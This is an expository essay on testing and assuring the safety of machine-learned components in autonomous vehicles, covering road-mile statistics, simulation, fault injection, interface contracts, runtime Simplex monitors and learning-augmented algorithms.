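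Wu and colleagues accept that joint training can resolve some self-defeating improvements, but list practical obstacles. Some models belong to outside suppliers, gradients cannot be calculated for some, and one model may serve hundreds of others with conflicting needs. Joint training also leaves entanglement inside the network, where any later training can change behaviour in situations nobody meant to alter. Engineers can no longer keep the other parts fixed by freezing their code.

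A common score for the path also weights all errors equally. It averages the distance between the network's path and the one a human driver took, so a metre of error on an empty road counts as much as a metre beside a cyclist. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found only a weak correlation between such scores, computed on recorded data, and driving quality. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven newer driving models. The model with the smallest distance error had the second-worst score when it drove in a simulator. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, though its published figures give −0.14. Seven models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relation with either value.

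A score that ignores the distance between paths and uses measures such as collisions, leaving the road and progress along the route did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight models. But SafeDrive, a cautious model, ranked third on this score and only fifth in the simulator, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. Testing the whole network on recorded data can therefore still give different results from testing the whole system in use.

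End-to-end training leaves the other obstacles in place and makes some of them harder to see. The worst-case sensitivities to be multiplied are now those of the network's layers, and there may be dozens of them. "Drive well" is no easier to specify than "detect pedestrians". Failures may be harder to trace, because there may be no list of detected objects to inspect or correct. If an end-to-end car runs a stop sign, its engineers may not be able to tell from its outputs whether it failed to recognise the sign or recognised it and drove on.

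## What testing the whole system can show

If the scores of a car's parts do not predict how it will drive, engineers can test the whole car and count its failures. This works well for frequent failures, but deaths are so rare that a convincing count takes an enormous number of miles, and the count no longer applies once the car or its surroundings change.

### Failure-free miles

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. It then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

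(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the system fails in at most about 3% of trials. The approximation is rough for small numbers of trials. For ten runs without a failure, as in the stop-sign simulation, it gives a bound of 30%, while the exact bound is about 26%.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this rule to cars. US drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving car would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. The table gives the miles needed for this and two harder claims, all at 95% confidence:

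| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, after a test with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second claim needs so many miles because its precision depends on the number of failures observed. Knowing a rate to within 20% takes about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures, however rare they are. The third row is for a car that really is 20% better, with a one-in-five chance that the test fails to show it. For a car that is only 5% better, the distance needed to show a lower death rate rises to 215 billion miles.

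### Driverless miles so far

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just under RAND's figure of 275 million. This does not settle the question about deaths, because RAND's figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo's safety page combines deaths with serious injuries. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes.

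The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (about 3, where the human rate predicts 58). That count is small, but even at the upper end of its 95% range (8.8 crashes), the reduction would be 85%.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined about 50 million of these miles, from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, counting doubtful cases as yes. Waymo's rate of crashes that met this test was 68% below that of human drivers, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% above that of human drivers,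 based on two crashes.

The size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adjusts its figure for unreported crashes and for the busier streets where its cars mostly drive, while Teoh and colleagues use police-reported crashes for the whole urban area. Waymo's adjustments seem reasonable, and its cars do better under either benchmark.

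The crash reports for the same 50 million miles included no fatal crash, but this is weak evidence that the fleet has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in those areas were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet that drove exactly like them would average 1.1 over 50 million miles and would have none about a third of the time.

Crash rates also leave out other kinds of harm, such as the 40-minute delay that a stationary Waymo caused an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut.

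### When the miles stop counting

The researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out, in a mailing-list discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that the calculation assumes neither the car nor its use changes. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, 1% of them in heavy rain. The rain miles alone give an upper bound of 3 deaths in 2.75 million miles, or 109 per 100 million. If the company then moves to a city where a fifth of driving is in heavy rain, its record is compatible with a death rate of about 22 per 100 million miles there, twenty times the human rate. Waymo says that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its miles there give no direct evidence of how its cars perform in snow.

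A software update raises the same problem. The National Academies committee warns that small changes to training data, model parameters or configuration can greatly change a system's behaviour. Strictly, the count should restart with every release. Waymo pools all its releases because splitting the miles would leave too few for a comparison, and notes that researchers do the same for other safety technologies. The pooled data are suitable for estimating how many crashes the service has prevented so far, but they are weaker evidence about the next release, which Waymo evaluates separately before deployment.

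Statisticians have tried to reuse some of the old evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) proposes a conservative Bayesian method that combines the test record with the limited prior knowledge an assessor can defend. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions that let assessors use evidence from before a software change if they can argue that the change was an improvement. It also describes staged deployment, in which a company starts with little exposure and increases it as safe operation accumulates.

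Evidence from old conditions can raise confidence in a vehicle only up to a limit. In an example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions give 84.4% confidence. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises this to 89.9%, where it levels off. The limit depends on the assessor's starting assumptions, including how confident they are that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones.

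Test results may also be correlated. If tests come in groups of ten that always pass or fail together, 1,000 tests without a failure are worth only 100 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.3%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for such dependence and reports that, surprisingly, seeing some failures can allow confidence in a car to eventually approach certainty. A plausible reason is that a perfect record might only mean that all the tests were alike, which a mix of passes and failures rules out.

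An attacker defeats the calculation altogether. Let a be the share of miles on which somebody attacks the car. Then

failure rate = (1 − a) × rate without attack + a × rate under attack

Miles without an attack can bound only the first rate. They give no information about the second rate, and the value of *a* depends on what people decide to do. Engineers can stage attacks and count the failures, but the 3/n bound then applies only to attacks sampled in the same way as the staged ones.

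### Recorded drives and simulated ones

Road testing is expensive, so developers test mostly on computers. In the cheapest method, engineers feed images from recorded drives to the driving network and compare its steering with the human driver's. This is an *open-loop* test, because the network's steering has no effect on the next image. In a *closed-loop* simulation, the network's steering moves the simulated car, and the next image shows the view from its new position.

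*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* tested 45 networks in CARLA, a driving simulator, both on recordings and by letting them drive. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between steering error on recordings and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39. Two networks had similar average errors, yet one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A mistake that lasts a second at a junction hardly changes an error averaged over hours of driving.

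Adding images from two cameras, one pointed 30 degrees to the left and the other 30 degrees to the right, raised the correlation to 0.77. Such images resemble what a car sees after straying from the expert's path. The experiment tested only steering; the simulator's expert controlled the throttle and brakes.

Dauner and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that the two kinds of test ranked two planners in opposite orders. A simple network given only the lane's centre line and the car's own motion predicted the human driver's path very well but drove poorly, while a planner made of hand-written rules predicted the path badly but drove much better.

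Newer work tries to predict driving performance better while still using inexpensive recordings. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, first repeated the CARLA comparison with 82 models on longer and busier routes, using a driving score that also penalises collisions and traffic violations. Two scores that had reached correlations of about 0.65 in the earlier study now reached 0.22 and 0.56. They then weighted each error according to the network's uncertainty, measured by how much its answers varied over several runs with random parts switched off. This raised the correlation to 0.69, from 0.61 for the best older score. Measuring uncertainty with several separate networks raised it to 0.80.

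These correlations probably overstate the benefit somewhat. The researchers deliberately weakened some of the 82 models, and the resulting spread in quality can inflate correlations, as in Schreier and colleagues' test of detectors. The new score also combines several errors using optimised weights, which would raise its correlation if the researchers chose those weights on the same models. On a small remote-controlled car in a pedestrian plaza, the plain average error tracked the driving score better than the weighted one. A more basic weakness is that weighting by uncertainty gives little weight to confident mistakes, which are the silent failures.

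NAVSIM, a 2024 benchmark, falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. It simulates the car's planned path for a few seconds and checks for collisions and progress. Other road users move as they did in the recording, so if the car brakes for a phantom obstacle, the driver behind it does not react. Aich and colleagues found that NAVSIM's score tracked driving performance less well in CARLA than on the benchmark for which its developers had validated it, but a similar score did well in Wang, Jiang and colleagues' comparison of published results. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds artificial images from positions near the recorded path, much like the side cameras in the CARLA study. Its score accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for the best earlier open-loop method.

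### Injecting faults

A simulator can also show what the rest of the car does with a particular error. The method is called *fault injection*:

1. Choose an interface, such as the list of detected objects that passes from the detector to the tracker.
2. Choose a corruption, such as deleting the stop sign for two seconds or moving it by a metre.
3. Run the car in a closed loop with the corrupted messages, and run it again from the same starting point without them.
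4. Record what the car did in both runs, then repeat with other timings, speeds and weather.

Injecting errors lets engineers estimate the probability of an outcome given an error. To get a failure rate, they must also know how often the error occurs. Suppose the detector loses the sign for less than a second in 1 of 100 approaches, and for more than two seconds in 1 of 10,000. Engineers inject each kind of gap 1,000 times. The car never runs the sign after a short gap, but does so 300 times after a long one. Long gaps then contribute 0.0001 × 0.3, or 3 violations per 100,000 approaches. By the 3/n rule, the true violation rate after a short gap could be up to 0.3%, so short gaps could contribute up to 0.01 × 0.003, which is also 3 per 100,000. Because short gaps are so much more common, engineers need to test them far more times than long gaps to rule out a contribution of that size.

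Injecting faults at random can miss nearly all the dangerous ones. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha and colleagues (2019) used a learned model of the car to choose which faults to inject and when. Testing driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu, they found 561 safety-critical faults in under four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none. A fault that endangers the car in simulation may still hardly ever occur.

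The realism of the injected errors therefore limits every result. For example, the stop-sign simulation dropped detections independently of one another, and a real detector may never make the errors that caused collisions in Sadeghi and colleagues' search. The false claims planted among language-model agents were also injected, and a random codeword is a less realistic error than a wrong date.

### Searching for rare failures

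*Adaptive stress testing*, which Lee and colleagues described in a 2020 paper, looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. A learning algorithm controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements, and earns a reward for causing a failure and for keeping the disturbances probable:

reward = log P(disturbances) + bonus if the system fails

Suppose a car fails when errors in an object's position add up to 60 centimetres, and each frame's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Relative to no error, a single error of 60 centimetres has a likelihood of e⁻¹⁸, while six errors of 10 centimetres in the same direction have a likelihood of e⁻³, about three million times higher. The reward therefore steers the search towards the six small errors, which engineers might never have thought to try. The search gives engineers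 an example of a failure to fix, but it doesn't measure how often the car fails, and an unsuccessful search does not prove that the car is safe.

*Importance sampling* does estimate the rate. Engineers make the dangerous events more common in the simulator, then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

weight = P(events in reality) / P(events in the simulation)

Suppose the car runs a stop sign only if the detector misses it in six critical frames, and it misses each frame independently with probability 0.1. The true failure rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Engineers raise the miss probability to 0.7 and simulate 1,000 approaches. The car now fails in about 118 of them, because 0.7⁶ is 0.118. Each failure gets the weight (0.1/0.7)⁶ = 0.0000085, so the estimate is

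118 × 0.0000085 / 1,000 ≈ 0.000001

with a standard error of about 9%. Ordinary simulation would need more than 130 million approaches for the same precision.

The reduction in simulation runs is smaller for real systems, because nobody knows in advance which events to make more common. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation* (O'Kelly et al., 2018) describes a test of a complete driving system on a simulated motorway that needed 2 to 20 times fewer runs than ordinary simulation.

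Any mistake in the assumed probabilities also carries over into the estimate. If fog hides the sign completely in one of every 10,000 approaches, the true failure rate in the example is at least 100 in a million. The calculation would still return one in a million, with the same small standard error.

### Agreement between simulator and road

By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. If simulated miles were as good as real ones, 10 billion without a death would put the death rate below 0.03 per 100 million miles, far lower than the human rate. But more simulated miles cannot reveal a hazard that the simulator leaves out. For example, Aich and colleagues note that the CARLA simulator does not model potholes or uneven brick roads.

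Reconstructing real crashes avoids some of this, because the hazard is known to have occurred. Waymo simulated its software in fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But because people caused these crashes, the simulations cannot reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

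Few published studies run the same scenarios in a simulator and with a real car. Fremont and colleagues (2020) did so in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, using a test track and a dummy pedestrian that crossed in front of the car. Of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of the safe ones were also safe there. This agreement is close enough for choosing which scenarios to test on a track, but far too loose to support a claim about one failure in a million, because about 7% of the scenarios that were safe in simulation were unsafe with the real car.

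## Designs that limit what a component's errors can do

Testing a whole car gives evidence about the conditions tested. Engineers can also design the system to limit the damage from a component's errors, and can sometimes prove that the design works. The proof usually relies on an *interface contract*, a stated limit on the component's errors. As long as the errors stay within that limit, the rest of the system keeps the car safe, however the component arrives at its answers.

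### A braking rule with a proof

Suppose a car approaches a stop line at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), and a learned model estimates the distance to the line ten times a second. The contract states that every estimate is within 2 metres of the true distance. With hard braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 15 metres to stop, and it travels 1.3 metres between estimates. The controller therefore brakes as soon as an estimate is no higher than

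15 + 1.3 + 2 = 18.3 metres

If an estimate is above 18.3 metres, the true distance is above 16.3 metres. The car covers 1.3 metres before the next estimate, so it is still more than 15 metres from the line when that estimate arrives. This argument does not depend on the camera or the network, and it applies to each later estimate. The car therefore always starts to brake with enough room, provided that the first estimate arrives early enough.

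The 2-metre margin can make the car brake earlier than it needs to. An estimate of 18.3 metres can also mean a true distance of 20.3 metres, and a car that brakes hard there stops 5.3 metres short of the line. If the error reaches 5 metres, the car may not brake until it is 12 metres away, and it overshoots by 3 metres. The proof also fails on a wet road, even if every estimate is perfect, because the car then needs more than 15 metres to stop.

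Designers should set the limit on a component's error according to what the rest of the system can tolerate. Smith, Denney and Pai point out in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (2020) that an accurate output can be dangerous and an inaccurate one harmless. For example, a lane-keeping model may correctly measure the distance to an old lane marking that no longer applies. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues recommend in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) that contracts also cover units, timing and the conditions in which the output is reliable. They want components to report "unknown" when those conditions do not hold.

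Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give a general definition. Let R be a set of safe states in which a suitable controller can keep the car. In the stop-line example, R contains every combination of distance and speed from which the car can still stop. For each true state x, the contract gives a set M(x) of permitted outputs, and it must meet two conditions:

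- **Conformance:** in every state in R, and in all the weather and lighting that the contract covers, the model's output is in M(x).
- **Correctness:** in every state in R, any output in M(x) leads the controller to an action that keeps the car in R.

Then a car that starts in R never leaves it. Engineers can prove correctness because it concerns only the controller and the car's physics. For a real camera and network, they can usually only check conformance on examples.

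### Acting on the riskiest possible state

A car cannot look up M(x) on the road, because it does not know its true state x. Miao and colleagues therefore take the model's output, find the states that could have produced it, and have the controller act as if the car were in the riskiest one. Under the 2-metre contract, the controller would treat an estimate of 20 metres as 18.

They had no contract for their detectors, so they trained a second network to predict the possible states from a detector's output. They trained it on about 5,000 pairs of detector outputs and true states. Its parameters are partly random, so running it several times on the same output gives a range of states.

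In the CARLA simulator, a car followed another vehicle in 54 scenarios, which combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all 54 when it knew the true positions. With the learned detectors, it collided or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with fog or rain and in none of the others. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe (73%), and the car took only 2.8% longer on average to finish them. The researchers chose extreme weather, so these rates don't apply to ordinary driving.

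In the other 12 scenarios, the true state fell outside the predicted range at some point. The safety proof requires the range to contain the true state 100% of the time, but on data that the second network had not seen in training, it did so 91.2% of the time. If the misses were independent, ten ranges in a row would all contain the true state only 40% of the time. The contract therefore probably also failed in many of the 33 successful runs, without causing harm. The controller also made a difference. With the same detectors and weather, nine of the 12 failures occurred with one controller and none with another.

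### Separate estimates for fog and clear weather

A contract with a single error rate for all conditions can hide the conditions in which the component is worst. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as "rainy night", and estimate the component's reliability in each. They applied the method to an object detector and a public set of street images. The results for people were:

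| Situation | People in the images | Found | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% |

The detector found 5 of 22 people (23%) in fog at dawn or dusk. The estimate is 25% because the method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every count, so that a few observations cannot produce an extreme result. For example, the detector missed the only truck on a foggy night, and the estimate for that case is 33% instead of zero. The sample of 22 people is small, but the 95% range for the fog result is roughly 8% to 45%, so the detector very probably does worse in these conditions than on average.

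Engineers can recombine the estimates for a place with different weather. If a fifth of the people on a route appeared in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest in clear daylight, the detector would find about 57% of them. This works only if the system identifies the conditions correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately mislabeled some clear-weather results as fog, the detector's estimated reliability in fog rose.

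The method assumes a roughly constant failure rate within each situation, and it counts every missed person equally, wherever they stand. The researchers have so far used it to estimate the reliability of single components, and they leave combining several components' contracts to future work.

### From a confusion matrix to a failure probability

*Closed-loop verification* calculates how a whole system can behave over many steps, including how its actions affect later inputs. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies it to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The system's network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it is pointing.

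Camera images are too complex for an exact analysis, so the researchers replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They grouped headings into straight, left and right, and positions into five bands. They then counted how often the network confused the groups on 11,108 test images. This count is called a *confusion matrix*. For the heading it was:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
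|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 (0%) |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The researchers used the percentages as transition probabilities. When the plane points straight ahead, the model of the system outputs "left" with probability 2,139/7,035 = 0.304. They added the controller's rules and a simple model of the plane's movement to produce a *Markov chain*, in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. A program called a *model checker* then calculates the probability that the plane leaves the taxiway (more than 8 metres from the centre line) or turns more than 35 degrees.

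One route to failure starts with the plane on the centre line and pointing straight ahead. The controller turns it right with probability 0.266, mostly because the network reads "left", which leaves the plane to the right of the line and pointing right. The controller then turns it right again, past the limit, only if the network makes another bad mistake, which has probability 0.037. The probability of both is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. A single misreading from the starting position is harmless, even though the network misreads a straight heading almost a third of the time.

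The model checker adds up all such routes, and took less than 0.1 seconds for a run of 30 steps. The program that calculated confidence intervals, to allow for uncertainty in the probabilities, could not get beyond four steps in two hours. It also left out confusions that never occurred in the test data. For example, the network never classified "left" as "right" in 2,101 images, but by the 3/n rule it could still do so up to 0.14% of the time.

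The researchers also added a check on the network's internal values that rejects images it is likely to misread. About 82.1% of images passed, and heading accuracy on those was 76%, up from 70%. After a rejection the system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The analysis gives every new picture the same 17.9% chance of rejection, so ten in a row would occur about once in 30 million attempts. But if rain causes one rejection, a second picture taken a moment later will probably be rejected too. The analysis also unrealistically treats misreadings as independent, because the Markov chain draws a fresh error from the confusion matrix at every step.

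Later studies relax some of these assumptions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions, and extends the method to treat such scenarios separately. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats the network's output as the true value plus an error, so the safety analysis needs only a limit on the error. It estimates that limit from data and lets it vary by state. *ScenicProver* (2025) combines proofs about some parts of a system with tests of others. On two example systems, it gave a stronger result than its predecessor did with the same amount of testing, given reasonable assumptions about the parts.

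### When the contract breaks

All these methods depend on how often the component exceeds its limit:

P(system fails) ≤ P(contract breaks) + P(system fails and the contract holds)

A proof can make the last term zero, but the first must still be estimated from data. By the 3/n rule, showing that the contract breaks in at most one approach in a million takes 3 million approaches without a breach, and the result applies only to similar conditions. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume the distribution of images does not change and the test images represent it.

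A change in the weather can make a component break its contract in every run. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, simulated an aircraft whose network was trained on images of clear mornings. The aircraft taxied normally for 20 seconds, until rain began. The network's estimates deteriorated immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs. An attacker can also search for conditions that break the contract. A checkerboard pattern that shifts a distance estimate by 4 metres breaks the 2-metre contract, so the braking proof no longer applies.

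Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that existing methods cannot provide provable guarantees for systems with learned components. They propose aiming for statistical guarantees that engineers can carry from the component to the system. This is reasonable, but a statistical guarantee is just as vulnerable to a change in the input distribution. Zheng and colleagues likewise report that direct verification of large networks faces severe problems of scale and specification. They recommend combining proofs about the simpler parts with protection while the system is running.

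### Switching to a simpler controller

The usual form of run-time protection is the *Simplex architecture*. A complex controller, which nobody has fully verified, normally runs the system. A monitor checks for danger, and a switching rule hands control to a simpler, verified controller when necessary. *Planning for Mistakes*, from the same Carnegie Mellon textbook as *Safety*, gives the example of a driverless train whose learned model sets the speed. If a motion sensor shows that the train is leaning dangerously in a curve, a safety controller brakes. The sensor measures the effect of the speed on the train, so the monitor does not need the correct speed as a reference.

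A state is *recoverable* if the simple controller can keep the system safe from there on, and the switch to that controller has to happen while the state is still recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule that shrinks the recoverable region by the most the state can change before the next check, and switches when the state leaves this smaller region.

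Suppose the simple controller only brakes hard, the car is again travelling at 30 mph, and the complex controller may accelerate at up to 3 m/s². At 16 metres from the line, the car can still stop if it brakes at once. If the monitor lets it accelerate for another tenth of a second, the car will be 14.6 metres from the line and need 15.7 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch controllers at about 17 metres. If it takes half a second to detect a problem, that distance rises to nearly 26 metres.

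The switching rule is only as good as the engineers' knowledge of the recoverable region (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026). *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses contracts to derive a switching rule for each component separately, which avoids analysing the whole system at once. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof about the simple controller with checks during operation. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of simulated F-16 aircraft sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

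Learned perception creates a further difficulty, because the monitor and the simple controller may rely on the same faulty estimates. A monitor that gets its distance to the stop line from the failing model will not see that the line is close. Sinha and colleagues therefore require a fallback that uses only measurements independent of the learned model. For a delivery drone, landing is an obvious choice, but a drone that simply descends may come down on a road or in a tree. Their controller works as follows:

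1. Choose a limit on the perception error in normal conditions, and plan a route that is safe for any error within it.
2. Plan a second route to a place where the drone can stay safe without its camera, such as the ground in an open field. This route may use only the independent measurements.
3. If no such second route exists, change the normal route until one does.
4. Switch to the second route when a monitor signals that the perception error may have exceeded the limit.

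The limit in the first step is a compromise, because a generous limit makes normal flight more cautious and a tight one triggers the fallback more often. The researchers set the monitor's threshold by applying conformal prediction to trial runs in the new conditions. On the taxiing simulator, this took orders of magnitude fewer examples than retraining the network would have. The guarantee holds for a whole run with a chosen probability, but only if the trial runs resemble later ones. Engineers can collect such runs before moving an aircraft to European runways, but not before an unforeseen kind of attack. No detector recognises every unfamiliar input, so some failures will not trigger the fallback.

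### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a monitor checks a car's perception ten times a second and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks. If perception really fails once in 1,000 hours, the monitor raises 36 false alarms an hour, or 36,000 for every real failure. Responding only after three alarms in a row would remove nearly all the false alarms if they were independent, but false alarms, like missed detections, tend to come in runs. Waiting also delays the response to real failures.

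It may be right to accept many unnecessary stops if failures are serious enough. If missing a failure is 1,000 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the car should stop whenever the probability of a failure is above about 0.1%. At that threshold, 999 stops in 1,000 are unnecessary. The calculation changes if stopping is dangerous, as it is on a motorway, or if hundreds of cars stop at once, as in San Francisco.

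A milder fallback makes a false alarm less disruptive. *Planning for Mistakes* suggests that a train whose lidar fails could continue on cameras alone, at a lower speed and with more distance to obstacles. For the car, slowing from 30 to 20 mph shortens the braking distance from 15 metres to less than 7. Some protections work without an alarm. Driverless trains usually run on fenced tracks, with platform doors that open only when a train is in the station. These barriers keep people off the track even if the obstacle detector never works.

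### A guarantee for any prediction error

For some problems, mathematicians can calculate exactly how much harm a wrong prediction can do. *Learning-augmented algorithms* use predictions but have a proven limit on how badly they can perform, even when the predictions are wrong. The standard example is the *ski-rental problem*, in which a skier can rent skis for 1 per day or buy them for b, but does not know how many days the season will last. A skier who knew the season would last x days would pay the smaller of x and b.

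Without a prediction, the skier can rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b. This never costs more than twice the optimum, and no deterministic rule has a better guarantee. If a model predicts a season of y days, a skier who trusts it completely buys on the first day when y is at least b and otherwise always rents. If skis cost 100 and the model predicts 10 days but the season lasts 1,000, this skier pays 1,000 in rent instead of 100 for skis. The ratio between the two costs grows without limit as the season gets longer.

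Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, limit the influence of the prediction with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. A smaller λ means more trust. The skier buys at the start of day λb if the model predicts at least b days, and at the start of day b/λ otherwise (rounding up). The cost is then at most

- 1 + λ times the optimum if the prediction is right, and
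- 1 + 1/λ times the optimum however wrong it is.

For λ = 0.5 and b = 100, the skier buys on day 50 or day 200. The table shows the worst cases:

| Prediction | Season | Skier pays | Optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, and right | 100 days or more | 49 + 100 = 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| Long, but wrong | 50 days | 49 + 100 = 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Short, and right | Under 100 days | The rent only | The same | 1.00 |
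| Short, but wrong | 200 days or more | 199 + 100 = 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

All the ratios are within the guaranteed limits of 1.5 and 3. With λ = 0.1, the limits are 1.1 and 11. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that for large b, no deterministic rule can improve one limit without worsening the other. Tossing a coin at the start to decide whether to trust the prediction completely does not help, because the expected cost still has no upper limit.

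The guarantee is possible because the prediction can affect the cost only through the day of purchase, and the rule allows only two days. The total cost of buying on either day is easy to calculate for every possible season length. The skier can also count the days as they pass and rent safely without a prediction, and buying skis does not change how long the season lasts. An attacker who controls the prediction can therefore do no more damage than an honest mistake could.

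Even in problems like this, guarantees for separate components do not simply combine. Zhao and colleagues explain that one component's output can change the problem that the next one has to solve. Suppose the second component's solution never costs more than three times the optimum for the problem it receives. If the first component's choice has raised that optimum to ten times the original, the final cost can be 30 times the original optimum.

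Driving does not meet most of the conditions that the ski-rental proof relies on. No formula gives the harm that follows from each perception error, because the harm depends on the road, the car and other people's reactions. The car's actions change what its camera sees next, and a collision cannot be undone. With perfect perception there might be no collision, and a ratio with zero harm as its denominator is meaningless. The car also has no equivalent of renting, an action that is safe without any prediction. Even braking to a halt can cause a crash if a lorry is close behind.
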